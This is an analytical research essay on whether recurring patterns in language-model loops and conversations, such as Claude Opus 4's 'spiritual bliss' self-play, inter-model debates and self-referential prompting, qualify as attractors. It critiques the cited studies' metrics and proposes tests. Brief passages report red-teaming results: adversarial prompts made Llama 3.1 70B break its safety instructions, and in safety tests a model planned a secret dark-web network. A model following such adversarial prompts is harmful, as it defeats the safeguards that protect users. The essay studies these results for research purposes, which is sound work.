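An attractor in this study is the average embedding of a cluster, a series of successive texts that stay similar to one another. This definition doesn't require texts outside the cluster to move toward it. The number of clusters also depends on how much variation the method allows, with five at the strictest setting, two at the middle one and one at the loosest. Showing contraction would require starting the rewriting loop from different sentences and checking whether the runs got closer together.

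Neither loop repeated a sentence exactly, and Tacheny reports no oscillation between clusters in either. But the published texts of the rewriting loop do alternate between two wordings. From round 3 to round 13, music "bridges" cultural divides in odd rounds and "transcends" cultural boundaries in even ones. The alternation returns from round 18 to round 24, with "bridges" in even rounds and "transcends" in odd ones. This resembles the pattern Wang and colleagues found, including the occasional slips that random sampling should cause.

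The negation loop alternates even more clearly. From round 20 on, sentences in even rounds describe reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, while those in odd rounds describe it as fixed, objective or ordered. Negating an idea twice tends to bring it back, so the instruction itself favours a pattern that repeats every two rounds.

The clustering method can't detect this pattern, because it requires successive texts to be similar. An exact cycle between two opposite sentences would produce no clusters, so it would also look exploratory. The movement of the embeddings also can't be "unbounded", as Tacheny describes it, because the method scales every embedding to length 1. Comparing each sentence with the one two rounds earlier would show whether the negation loop is wandering or mostly going back and forth.

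## Do conversations settle into attractors?

Conversations between two copies of a language model often settle into a recognisable subject or style. No one yet knows whether they would return to it after a disturbance, so it is too early to call these patterns attractors in the mathematical sense. In a conversation with a person, a steady pattern may come from the person's messages rather than the model.

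### Self-play and chats with people

In self-play, two instances of the same model reply to each other in a closed loop. Unlike the paraphrasing loops that fall into exact cycles, this loop keeps the whole transcript, so its state never repeats while the transcript fits in the context. Even if both instances kept sending "Goodbye", the growing history could eventually make the model write something else.

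Claims about attractors in self-play concern an observable, such as the topic or tone of the latest messages. An experiment with 30 or 60 messages can show that conversations reach a certain tone and keep it for a while, although the tone might still change later. Experimenters have to interrupt the conversations to test whether they return to that tone.

A chat with a person is driven instead, since the person may steer it, correct it or change the subject.

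### The "spiritual bliss" finding

The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic published in May 2025 on tests of its new model. In one test, Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom."

In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, emoji or empty space that stood for silence. Anthropic called this "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state for Claude Opus 4" and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

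Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5%, 54 times on average. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, but one of them contained it 2,725 times. These counts cover whole conversations, so they show that the themes were common but not when they began or how long they lasted.

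Anthropic's 90 to 100% figure refers to the philosophical discussions near the start of the conversations. For cosmic unity, Anthropic says only "most". Later papers have sometimes wrongly applied the figure to later stages. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) states that more than 90% of the conversations pass through all the stages, and *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) states that virtually all of them end in the bliss state.

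When the instances could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they stopped before the spiritual stage. Being able to end the conversation changes the update rule, because an ended conversation stays ended. The spiritual stage therefore seems to depend on both instances having to keep replying.

The bliss state also appeared in automated safety tests, in which Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The model entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of these conversations. In one example, it began by planning a secret network on the dark web and ended with lines such as "The pathless path is walked." These tests are better evidence of attraction than the open-ended conversations, because they started far from spiritual topics. But most of them didn't reach the state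 within 50 turns, and it's unclear whether longer runs would have changed that.

One proposed explanation is amplification. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Anthropic's Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described "some sort of feedback loop". Ko and Geiping cite the writer Scott Alexander's more specific version, in which each instance responds with a slightly stronger form of the other's positive tendencies.

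A one-variable model shows how a conversation could settle into an attractor. Let *w* be the warmth of a message, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (effusive), and suppose the next message has warmth tanh(1.5*w*). If the first message has a warmth of 0.05, the next five have warmths of 0.07, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35, and the values approach a stable fixed point near 0.86. A neutral tone (*w* = 0) is also a fixed point, but an unstable one.

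The same rule takes a slightly hostile start to −0.86. If conversations amplify whatever tone they begin with, those that open with hostility should settle into a hostile attractor, but if they amplify only warmth, those conversations should either recover or stay as they are. Anthropic's open-ended conversations were all warm, so they can't show which is true.

### Bliss in other models

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same progression in seven models from six developers. Each model had five 60-message conversations with itself. Every conversation began with "Hello!" and used a prompt that gave both speakers complete freedom.

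Two Claude models served as judges. They sorted the conversations into six phases:

1. Ordinary, task-focused exchange
2. Reflection on the interaction itself
3. Philosophical discussion
4. Gratitude
5. Spiritual or meditative language
6. Symbols and very short messages

Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each whole conversation, and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 14-message windows, each starting two messages after the previous one. The researchers counted phases 5 and 6 as the bliss attractor.

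DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The pattern therefore occurs in models from more than one company, and it can last for at least 30 messages.

The judging method may exaggerate how orderly the progression is. The judges' instructions name the "Spiritual Bliss Attractor" and state that conversations between AIs tend to converge toward it, which revealed what the researchers were looking for. Each window also shares 12 of its 14 messages with the next one, so the classified phase changes slowly even if the conversation changes abruptly.

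The six phases also don't include a category for conversations that settle into a different pattern. In the published Grok example, the later messages all begin "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch" and then describe another step in an imaginary court case. The judge assigned this conversation to phase 1 despite its very regular pattern. GPT-4.1 nano's example ends with instructions for making a PDF but is labelled "gratitude emergence".

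Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted the phase against its rate of change. In the bliss conversations, the rate approached zero in phases 5 and 6, which they consider consistent with a "stable node", a type of attracting fixed point. But phase 6 is the top of the scale, so any conversation that reaches it and stays there will have a rate of zero. The plot shows that the classification levelled off, but it doesn't show that a conversation would return to the same phase after an interruption.

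DeepSeek V4 Flash reached bliss in all five conversations that began with "Hello!", but in none of the three that used the same prompt and opened with an arithmetic problem. It also didn't reach bliss in one conversation between two "tax accountants" or in one between two accountants who help clients evade taxes. If bliss is an attractor for this model, either its basin excludes some starting points or some conversations need more than 60 messages to get there.

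A finished conversation also affects what a model does with new input. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer all 42 questions in a worldview survey when its conversation was still in the context, but answered all of them when it wasn't.

Most other models responded safely to harmful requests more often after a conversation with themselves, and the increase was larger after conversations that ended in bliss. However, the bliss conversations mostly came from a different set of models, so differences between models may explain the larger increase. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer.

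### Debates between models

In each of Ko and Geiping's runs, two model instances discussed one of 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, for 20 turns. One instance supported a position and the other opposed it. Some runs paired two instances of the same model, and others paired different models.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of models. The abstract mentions seven, the methods section lists ten, and the main table on self-play covers eight. The analysis of debates between different models covers seven. The eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for 10 turns. The list of ten also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which appears in the analysis of style, and two versions of Qwen 3.5 that the tables don't distinguish.

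Ko and Geiping converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. In self-play, the conversations began in a shared region and gradually separated by model. By the last message, each model's conversations occupied a broad region of their own.

They call these regions "attractor-like basins" and explain that this is an analogy with dynamical systems. In the abstract, they drop the qualification and call the self-play trajectories "model-specific attractors". Strictly, regions where conversations end would be attractors, not basins.

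Several controls support the finding that each model's conversations end in a characteristic region. The models remained separated when both speakers had neutral roles, and the separation was similar with a different embedding model. For selected settings, three runs with different random draws ended in comparable regions. A fixed writing style could produce much of this separation, but its effect should be visible from a model's first reply. The separation instead grew gradually, which suggests that something builds up during the conversation.

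Some of the debates seem to settle. In debates between GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap in wording between successive turns rose to 0.67–0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Grok and Claude, it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. Conversations kept moving away from their original topics, so their subject matter had not settled by turn 20.

Ko and Geiping also compared how far apart the 20 topics were at the first and last turns. The spread shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 but grew for the other five models. We would expect it to shrink if every topic led to the same small attractor. However, six models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, 0.3132, which suggests that this turn is the opening statement every model received, not the model's own reply. If so, the comparison doesn't show whether a model's replies became more or less alike.

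### What the basin score measures

Ko and Geiping's main evidence for separate regions is a score computed for each model. For model *A*, the score is the average squared distance between *A*'s endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of *A*'s endpoints from their mean. Ko and Geiping interpret any value above 1 as separation, and all eight models score above 1.

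But they would exceed it with almost any data. The following calculation isn't in the paper. The average squared distance between the points of two sets is always the sum of the two spreads and the squared distance between the centres:

*W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*) + |μ*ᴀ* − μ*ʙ*|²

Dividing by *W*(*A*) gives

*S*(*A*) = 1 + (*W*(*B*) + |μ*ᴀ* − μ*ʙ*|²) / *W*(*A*)

The fraction can't be negative, and it is zero only if all of *B*'s endpoints lie at *A*'s centre. Two identical sets score 2. For example, suppose both models have endpoints at −1 and 1. Each set has a spread of 1, and the four squared distances between their points are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Four of the eight models score less than 2.

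The appendix contains the numbers needed to remove the automatic part of the score. The table's third column is the squared distance from the model's centre to the nearest other model's centre, divided by the model's own spread. The last column is Ko and Geiping's F-ratio, which is the variance between all the models' centres divided by that same spread.

| Model | Basin score | Squared distance between centres / own spread | F-ratio |
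|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 1.09 | 4.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 2.14 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.55 | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Gemini Flash's score is high partly because the endpoints of its neighbour, GPT-4o mini, are about twice as spread out as Gemini's. This difference in spread adds 2 to Gemini's score regardless of where the centres are.

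The centres seem to differ by more than chance. The squared distance between the centres of Grok and Gemini Flash is about 0.10, while random variation alone would produce about 0.02 if the 20 topics give independent endpoints. Two sets of endpoints can also be distinct even when their centres are close compared with their spread, because the spread is divided among many directions in a 384-dimensional space.

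The silhouette score, another of the paper's measures, gives weak evidence that the endpoints separate by model. On a two-dimensional projection, it is 0.066 when the endpoints are grouped by model and −0.032 when they are grouped by topic. Shuffling the labels shows that the first value is unlikely to be due to chance, but a value so close to zero means that the models' endpoints overlap heavily in the projection. Together, these results suggest that models end debates differently on average, but they don't show that each model has a clearly bounded region or that anything draws conversations into it.

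### Do models pull each other?

When different models debated, Ko and Geiping measured whether each ended closer to its partner's usual endpoint. Let *s*ᴀ and *s*ʙ be the two models' self-play endpoints on a topic, and *m* the endpoint of model *A* when it debates model *B*. The pull on *A* is

α = (*m* − *s*ᴀ) · (*s*ʙ − *s*ᴀ) / |*s*ʙ − *s*ᴀ|²

The measure is 0 if *A* hasn't moved along the line from *s*ᴀ to *s*ʙ, and 1 if *A* has moved all the way. The averages range from 0.27 for Claude Haiku, which the researchers interpret as resistance, to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, which they interpret as malleability.

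However, this measure can be positive when neither model affects the other. Suppose the three endpoints are unrelated, with *A* at (1, 0, 0) in self-play, *B* at (0, 0, 1) in self-play and *A* at (0, 1, 0) in the debate. All three points are equally far apart, so the debate brings *A* no closer to *B*, yet α is 0.5. This happens because random variation in *s*ᴀ affects both the starting point of the movement and the direction in which α measures it. Ko and Geiping calculated a baseline for sideways movement but not for the pull.

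The difference between two models' pulls is more informative, because this bias cancels out if both vary equally from run to run. GPT-4o mini's pull toward Claude Haiku was 0.51 larger than Haiku's pull toward GPT-4o mini, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.57. Nemotron, Gemini Flash and Grok were also pulled more toward Haiku than Haiku was toward them. Between Haiku and Qwen 3.5, the difference was only 0.04, and the interval included zero. The result for GPT-4.1 nano is less certain than its high average suggests, because the table of pairs shows it with only one partner, GPT-4o mini.

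On average, the endpoints of two models were 23.6% closer together when the models debated each other than when each debated itself. Some of this difference is expected, because two messages from one conversation share a history, while the endpoints from self-debate come from separate conversations.

Changes in style are clearer evidence of influence. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each message from 0 to 1 for how much it commented on the conversation itself. In self-play, Claude Haiku did this far more than the other models. Its partners scored about 0.15 higher on average when talking with Haiku than in their own self-play. In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had really tested their agreement. Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to comment on the conversation too.

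Ko and Geiping describe such shifts as attraction between basins. Two different models talking to each other form a new closed loop with its own update rule. The attractors of this loop, if it has any, needn't lie at or between those of the two self-play loops.

### Broken instructions in driven dialogues

Researchers have also claimed to find attractors in conversations where the pressure on the model is mostly external. In one exploratory experiment, a researcher ran 26 long dialogues with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In 14 of them, the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't", and the other 12 used adversarial prompts to test its safety instructions. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and the researcher classified 20 of these breaks as sudden "snaps" rather than gradual drift. The snaps happened most often around turn 10.

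The researcher also recorded activations every five turns from turn 5 to turn 30. Activations from failed dialogues formed three fairly tight clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.606, compared with 0.209 for successful dialogues. The researcher concluded that breaking an instruction acts like an attractor.

Tight clusters are weak evidence for this, because they don't show how the activations move. The three clusters also had 16, 4 and 1 members. Some of the suddenness may come from the measurements. A ban on contractions counts as broken at the first contraction, which can make a gradual change look sudden. The recordings were also five turns apart, so a change that took three turns would look like a jump.

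The user's messages are another possible explanation. All 12 safety dialogues failed, which the researcher attributes to the strength of the adversarial prompts. Continued adversarial prompts may keep the model breaking its instructions even if there is no attractor. Its earlier violations also stay in the transcript, where it can imitate them. An experiment could separate these effects by stopping the adversarial prompts after the first violation, then comparing how the model continues from the original transcript and from a copy in which the violation has been corrected.

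### An attractor inferred from single prompts

Berg and colleagues claim to have found an attractor that models can reach without a long conversation. They instructed GPT, Claude and Gemini models to "focus on any focus itself" and to feed their output back into their input, and after each model replied, they asked it about any "direct subjective experience". Six of the seven models produced claims of such experience in 96 to 100% of trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 66%. In the control conditions, which included writing about Roman history, the rates were almost all zero, except for Claude Opus 4.

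The researchers asked for a feedback loop in the instruction, but their experiment added none beyond the one in ordinary generation. Each trial had only a few messages, and they did not measure how the text or the activations changed during the trial.

Berg and colleagues base their case for a shared attractor on a separate question, which the models answered by describing their current state in five adjectives. The answers after the self-focus prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.587 to 0.628 in the control conditions. Berg and colleagues argue that models from different developers wouldn't normally agree so closely, so the models may be settling into the same internal state.

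A shared prompt can make answers similar without any attractor. If several models described a lemon in five adjectives, many would probably choose "yellow" and "sour". The average also includes pairs of answers from the same model, so it doesn't measure only agreement between models. The very small *p*-values depend on treating the 9,591 pairs as independent, but those pairs come from only 139 answers.

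Berg and colleagues showed that a particular kind of prompt reliably changes what models say about themselves, but this can happen without an attractor. To test for an attractor, one could let the models continue for many turns after different opening prompts and check whether their descriptions of themselves become more similar.

### When drift levels off

A conversation with a user may also drift from its original goal and then level off. *Drift No More?* models this drift as a bounded random process. The level where the drift settles depends on the user as well as the model, so even a roughly constant level may not be an attractor of the model alone.

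Suppose *d* is the amount of drift, the model carries over a share *a* of it to the next turn, and each user message adds *u*. The update is *d* → *ad* + *u*, which has a fixed point at *u*/(1 − *a*). Three very different models can level off at the same point:

| Share carried over, *a* | Push from each message, *u* | Final level | Drift after 3 turns, starting from 0 | Drift 3 turns after the pushes stop |
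|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, the model's drift depends only on the latest message. It stays at 0.5 because the user keeps pushing by the same amount. Someone who saw only the final level couldn't tell this case from the other two, but could by changing the user's messages or stopping the pushes.

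Real users also respond to what the model writes. Suppose the model carries over all of its drift (*a* = 1), and the user's message adds 0.3 but also corrects 60% of the current drift. The update is then *d* → 0.4*d* + 0.3, which again settles at 0.5, but only because the user corrects the drift.

A researcher can remove this feedback by replaying the same user messages to copies of the model that start with different amounts of drift. In the example with *a* = 1, the copies would stay as far apart as they began, because the replayed messages add the same amount to each. With *a* = 0.5, the gap would halve each turn. Replayed messages may stop making sense as replies once the conversations diverge, so this test works best with messages that don't depend on the model's exact wording, such as a fixed series of questions.

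## What must an experiment show before a pattern is called an attractor?

An experiment must show that the system returns to the pattern after a small disturbance, that no outside input is holding the system there, and that the pattern lasts as the run continues. Neuroscientists apply a similar standard to the brain. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) describes returning after a slight perturbation as the main feature of an attractor. It cites experiments in which researchers used light to disturb neurons in rodents during a delay and found that the neurons' activity was stable.

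Kaplanski's study of text loops is the most detailed attempt to set such a standard for language models. It calls a loop "attractor-like" only if the loop meets at least three of four criteria, and a strong attractor only if it meets all four.

### Four criteria

Kaplanski ran gpt-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.8 in five loops:

- Continuation: the model continues a text, and the program appends each output.
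- Paraphrase: each paraphrase replaces the text before it.
- Summarise and negate: the model sums up the text and negates it, and the result replaces the text.
- Dialogue: a curious user and a helpful agent take turns, and the transcript grows.
- Drill-down dialogue: an explorer keeps asking an expert for more detail about one idea.

The first three loops had 1,350 runs each and the dialogue had 450, with each run lasting 40 steps. The drill-down dialogue had only 25 runs. After each step, the program converted the last 4,000 characters of the text into an embedding, reduced it to ten numbers and assigned it to one of 12 clusters. A run's basin was the cluster it occupied most often in its last 12 steps.

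The criteria are as follows:

1. Predictable basins. A classifier must predict a run's basin from an earlier embedding with at least 70% accuracy.
2. Recurrence above chance. The run must return to similar embeddings, or stay in one cluster, more than comparison runs do. The difference must be at least two standard deviations, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of at least 0.5.
3. Agreement across embedding models. Recurrence must fall in the same class (above 0.70, below 0.40 or between) with at least two of three embedding models.
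4. Re-entry, contraction or collapse. At least one of four signs must appear: runs from the same start barely spread apart late on (a growth exponent of at most 0.015), texts alternate between two forms, recurrence reaches 0.90 while runs spread in few directions, or runs that leave their basin come back more often than chance predicts.

The second criterion uses two kinds of comparison run. A time-shuffled run contains the same embeddings in random order. In a no-feedback run, the model writes every text from the original prompt alone, so no output affects a later one. The dialogue had only a time-shuffled run for comparison.

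### How the loops scored

The accuracy column below comes from the stricter version of the first criterion. The classifier predicts from step 10 and is tested on prompt families it hasn't seen, so recognising a familiar kind of prompt doesn't help.

| Loop | Accuracy | Recurrence | Recurrence without feedback | Recurrence when shuffled | Sign of re-entry, contraction or collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
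| Continuation | 0.73 | 0.289 | 0.902 | 0.377 | Growth exponent of 0.008 |
| Paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.886 | Alternation |
| Summarise and negate | 0.63 | 0.924 | 0.706 | 0.932 | High recurrence in few directions |
| Dialogue | 0.34 | 0.210 | Not run | 0.315 | Growth exponent of 0.011 |

With familiar prompt families, the first three loops met all four criteria. On the stricter reading, Kaplanski finds that no loop clearly meets all four. He still calls the first three attractor-like and the dialogue borderline, but the drill-down dialogue fails.

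Even this verdict is more lenient than the study's own rules, which, applied literally, leave only the continuation loop with three passes. The continuation and paraphrase loops recurred less than their no-feedback runs. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another anyway, so recurrence can be high without an attractor. Kaplanski passes these two loops and the dialogue on the second criterion because they stayed in one cluster for long stretches, but he didn't test those stretches against the comparison runs. Under his rules, a missing measurement is a failure, and a loop must beat the stronger comparison. The summarise-and-negate loop doesn't beat its shuffled runs.

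Comparing a run with a shuffled copy is a poor test of recurrence. The measure leaves out pairs of embeddings up to three steps apart, and shuffling changes only which pairs those are. In a run that changes gradually, these are the most similar pairs, so the run will score below its shuffled copy whether or not it has an attractor.

The other criteria are also easier to meet than their names suggest. A loop that never changed its text would have perfectly predictable basins. The continuation loop passes the agreement criterion because its recurrence is low under all three embedding models. It also passes the contraction criterion, which allows runs to spread apart by up to 1.5% per step, because its runs were spreading by about 0.8%.

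### How much text causes a lasting change

Kaplanski also tested what happens when a loop is disturbed, which none of the four criteria involves. In these separate experiments, mainly on the continuation loop, the program injected text from a late stage of another run at step 15 of 30. Without an injection, 35% of paired runs ended in different clusters because of random sampling. When one run in each pair received an injection, the figure was 42% with 20 tokens and 67% with 400, so the injection added at most 32 percentage points.

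The rate passed 50% at about 40 tokens, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242. This is sometimes a temporary change, so Kaplanski also counted runs that changed cluster at the injection and were still outside their old cluster at the end. A stricter count required them to end in the same new cluster:

| Text the loop remembers | Injected tokens | Changed cluster at injection | Ended outside the old cluster | Ended in the same new cluster |
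|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | 35% | 28% | 16% |
| Everything | 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| Everything | 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| Everything | 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| Everything | 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The 28% follows from the run counts. Kaplanski's figure of 36% can't be right for the same 200 runs, because it would mean 72 runs, and only 69 changed cluster at the injection.

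With full memory, it took about 400 tokens (300 words) of injected text to move half the runs out of their old cluster for the rest of the experiment. With limited memory, no injection of up to 400 tokens did this. The injected text dropped out of the limited memory within 10 to 15 steps, so runs that returned to their old cluster may have done so because the text was no longer there.

The runs that returned to their original cluster matter most in deciding whether that cluster is an attractor. Of the 69 runs that changed cluster in the limited-memory loop, only 13 returned, while 32 stayed in the new cluster and 24 moved to a third. This is weak evidence of attraction to the original clusters. A larger attractor is still possible. Another clustering method found only one or two dense regions in the continuation loop, so many of the changes may have been movements within one region.

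The loops that replace their text seem to recover better. In the test described earlier, where the program didn't store the injection, 12 to 32% of their runs ended in a different cluster, compared with 36 to 40% for the continuation loop. However, the paraphrase loop's clusters mostly reflect the subject of the starting text, so a run that stays in one cluster may only show that the model kept paraphrasing the same subject.

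Injecting 20 tokens of off-topic text into the dialogue led to a different final cluster in 70% of runs, and injecting 400 tokens did so in 58%. An 80-token injection had less effect at step 25 than at step 15 (52% against 78%), which Kaplanski interprets as the basin hardening over time. But after the later injection, the runs also had only four steps left to diverge.

All these figures come from gpt-4o-mini. A partial repeat with gpt-4.1-nano, also from OpenAI, showed the same broad differences between loops but didn't include the measurements of lasting change.

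### What such criteria cannot establish

An observable can settle while the state keeps changing. In the continuation loop, each step adds about 600 characters, so successive 4,000-character windows share about 85% of their text. This overlap alone makes a run appear to stay in one cluster. The choice of window also affects measured recovery. At 400 tokens with limited memory, 16% of runs stayed in the same new cluster with the 4,000-character window, compared with 27% when Kaplanski embedded only the latest output.

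One can check whether an observable leaves out something important by finding runs that share its current value but have different histories. If the runs behave differently from then on, the observable isn't a state. Correctness failed this check in the code-repair loops described earlier.

A finite run can't show a long-run limit either. In the table, fewer runs ended in the same new cluster at 2,000 tokens than at 1,500 or 3,000, which could suggest an unusual arrangement of basins. But when Kaplanski continued the runs for 50 more steps, the gap between the 2,000-token rate and the average of the other two shrank from 14 percentage points to 4 with the original clusters, and the 95% interval then included zero.

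Longer experiments do put an upper limit on how often runs leave a pattern. Suppose 100 independent runs each stay in it for 50 steps and none leaves. If the chance of leaving is the same at every step, it is below about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, with 95% confidence. The average stay would then be at least about 1,700 steps, but the pattern could still be metastable.

### A procedure for any timescale

The following six steps apply to layers, tokens and turns:

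1. Name the state and the update map. Choose the observable, and decide which values count as the same, before looking at the results.
2. Say which input stays fixed. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025), the researchers kept a recurrent network's stimulus on until its activity became stationary, and then used the Jacobian to check that the fixed point was stable. In a chat, one can replay a fixed series of user messages.
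3. Start from varied states, including some far from the pattern. If every run starts close to it, the experiment can't show how far the basin extends.
4. Disturb some runs and watch for return. Copy a run that has reached the pattern, change one copy slightly and continue both with the same input. Repeat this with larger changes.
5. Compare with a run without feedback. For turns, have the model write each reply from the opening message alone. For tokens, have it read text from another source. For layers, record what each layer adds to the undisturbed vector and add the same amounts to the disturbed one.
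6. Extend the run well beyond the time it took to settle. This isn't possible for the layers of an ordinary transformer.

Testing with fixed input isn't always enough to show an attractor, because constant input can keep even a system without memory in a constant state. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) therefore requires a brain network's activity patterns to stay the same across many inputs, after the input they normally respond to is removed, and during both waking and sleep. A language-model experiment could similarly change or remove the instruction that first produced a pattern and check whether the pattern persists.

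The fourth step must record both whether a disturbed run becomes steady again and where it ends up. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* illustrates this.

A 2026 paper studies grids of cells that all update through the same small neural network, trained to form an image. After a disturbance, the grids didn't properly return to their original oscillation and may have settled into a different attractor. Training constrains only the visible colours, so many hidden states can fit the same image.

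For layers, the fifth step should measure straight-line distance rather than angle, because adding the same amounts to both vectors can shrink the angle between them, as shown earlier. Such an addition leaves the straight-line distance unchanged, so if that distance shrinks in the real run, the layers must have responded to the disturbance.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers notice that two copies of a chat model often end up exchanging poems when they talk to each other.

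The state consists of the full contexts of both copies, including their instructions. The update map appends one reply, using fixed weights and a temperature of 0.8. No outside messages arrive. The observable is the form of the last four messages, and a conversation counts as "in verse" if at least three of the four are poems.

The researchers run 200 conversations, 20 from each of ten kinds of opening. 150 of them are in verse by message 40, and the researchers make two disturbed copies of each of these. They add four prose messages to both copies, and in one they also rewrite all the earlier poems as prose. The model then writes 20 more messages in each copy, and the researchers compare the copies with the undisturbed conversations at message 64.

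| Test | Conversations in verse |
|---|---|
| All openings, message 40 | 150 of 200 |
| Openings about tax, message 40 | 2 of 20 |
| Every reply written from the opening alone | 8 of 200 |
| Undisturbed, message 64 | 141 of 150 |
| Four prose messages added, message 64 | 120 of 150 |
| Prose added and earlier poems rewritten, message 64 | 45 of 150 |
| Undisturbed, message 400 | 138 of 150 |

In the run without feedback, the openings alone rarely produce poems. After the four prose messages, 80% of conversations return to verse, with a 95% interval of about 73 to 86%. Only 30% do so when the earlier poems are missing from the transcript, so the return depends mostly on those poems. Few conversations about tax reach verse within 40 messages, so they may lie outside the basin or need more messages.

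The extension distinguishes slow escape from recovery. Between messages 40 and 64, 6% of the undisturbed conversations leave verse. If 6% of the remaining conversations left every 24 messages after that and none returned, about 59 of the 150 would still be in verse at message 400. In fact, 138 are, so either conversations that leave tend to return or the rate of leaving falls sharply. Tracking individual conversations would show which of these happened.

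These results would support the claim that verse attracts this model's conversations over hundreds of messages, at least after poems have appeared in the transcript. They would not establish an attractor in the strict sense, because the transcript keeps growing and random sampling could still end the pattern later.

### The case for a looser meaning

Researchers have good reasons to use the word more loosely. Mathematicians don't agree on a single definition, and researchers need a name for patterns that recur across many openings and random draws. The idea can suggest useful experiments, such as Kaplanski's injections. Many authors also state the limits of their claims. Kaplanski says his measurements don't prove the model has classical attractors, and Ko and Geiping call their basins an analogy.

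If a conversation is said to be in an attractor, readers will expect it to return to its subject after a brief interruption and to stay on it if the conversation continues. Someone who wants to change the behaviour may then decide that a single correction won't work and that only a new prompt, memory rule or model will. But if the user's messages were sustaining the behaviour, changing those messages would be enough. Most of the studies that use the word for conversations never tested whether the conversations return to their subject or stay on it.

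Mathematicians define attractors differently, but this problem remains because their definitions still concern what happens to other starting states in the long run. Researchers also drop hedges, as Ko and Geiping do in their abstract. Kaplanski's glossary describes an attractor as something a loop returns to after small disturbances, yet a loop can meet all four of his criteria without anyone disturbing it.

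Plainer terms are available for the weaker findings:

| Finding | Plainer term | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Final states fall into groups | Clusters | Whether states moved towards them |
| Many runs end with the same subject or style | Common ending | Whether disturbed runs return |
| A measurement stops changing | Plateau | Whether the state has settled, and whether input is holding it there |
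| Runs from different starts become alike | Convergence | Whether their shared path settles |
| A text repeats exactly | Repetition loop | Whether other texts lead to it |
| Runs stay for a long time and then leave | Metastable pattern | Whether they later return |
| Disturbed runs come back during the experiment | Recovery | Whether they would stay |

Stating the conditions makes these terms more informative. In the invented experiment, readers learn more from "80% of conversations returned to verse within 20 messages of a four-message interruption" than from "verse is an attractor", and another researcher could check the first claim directly.
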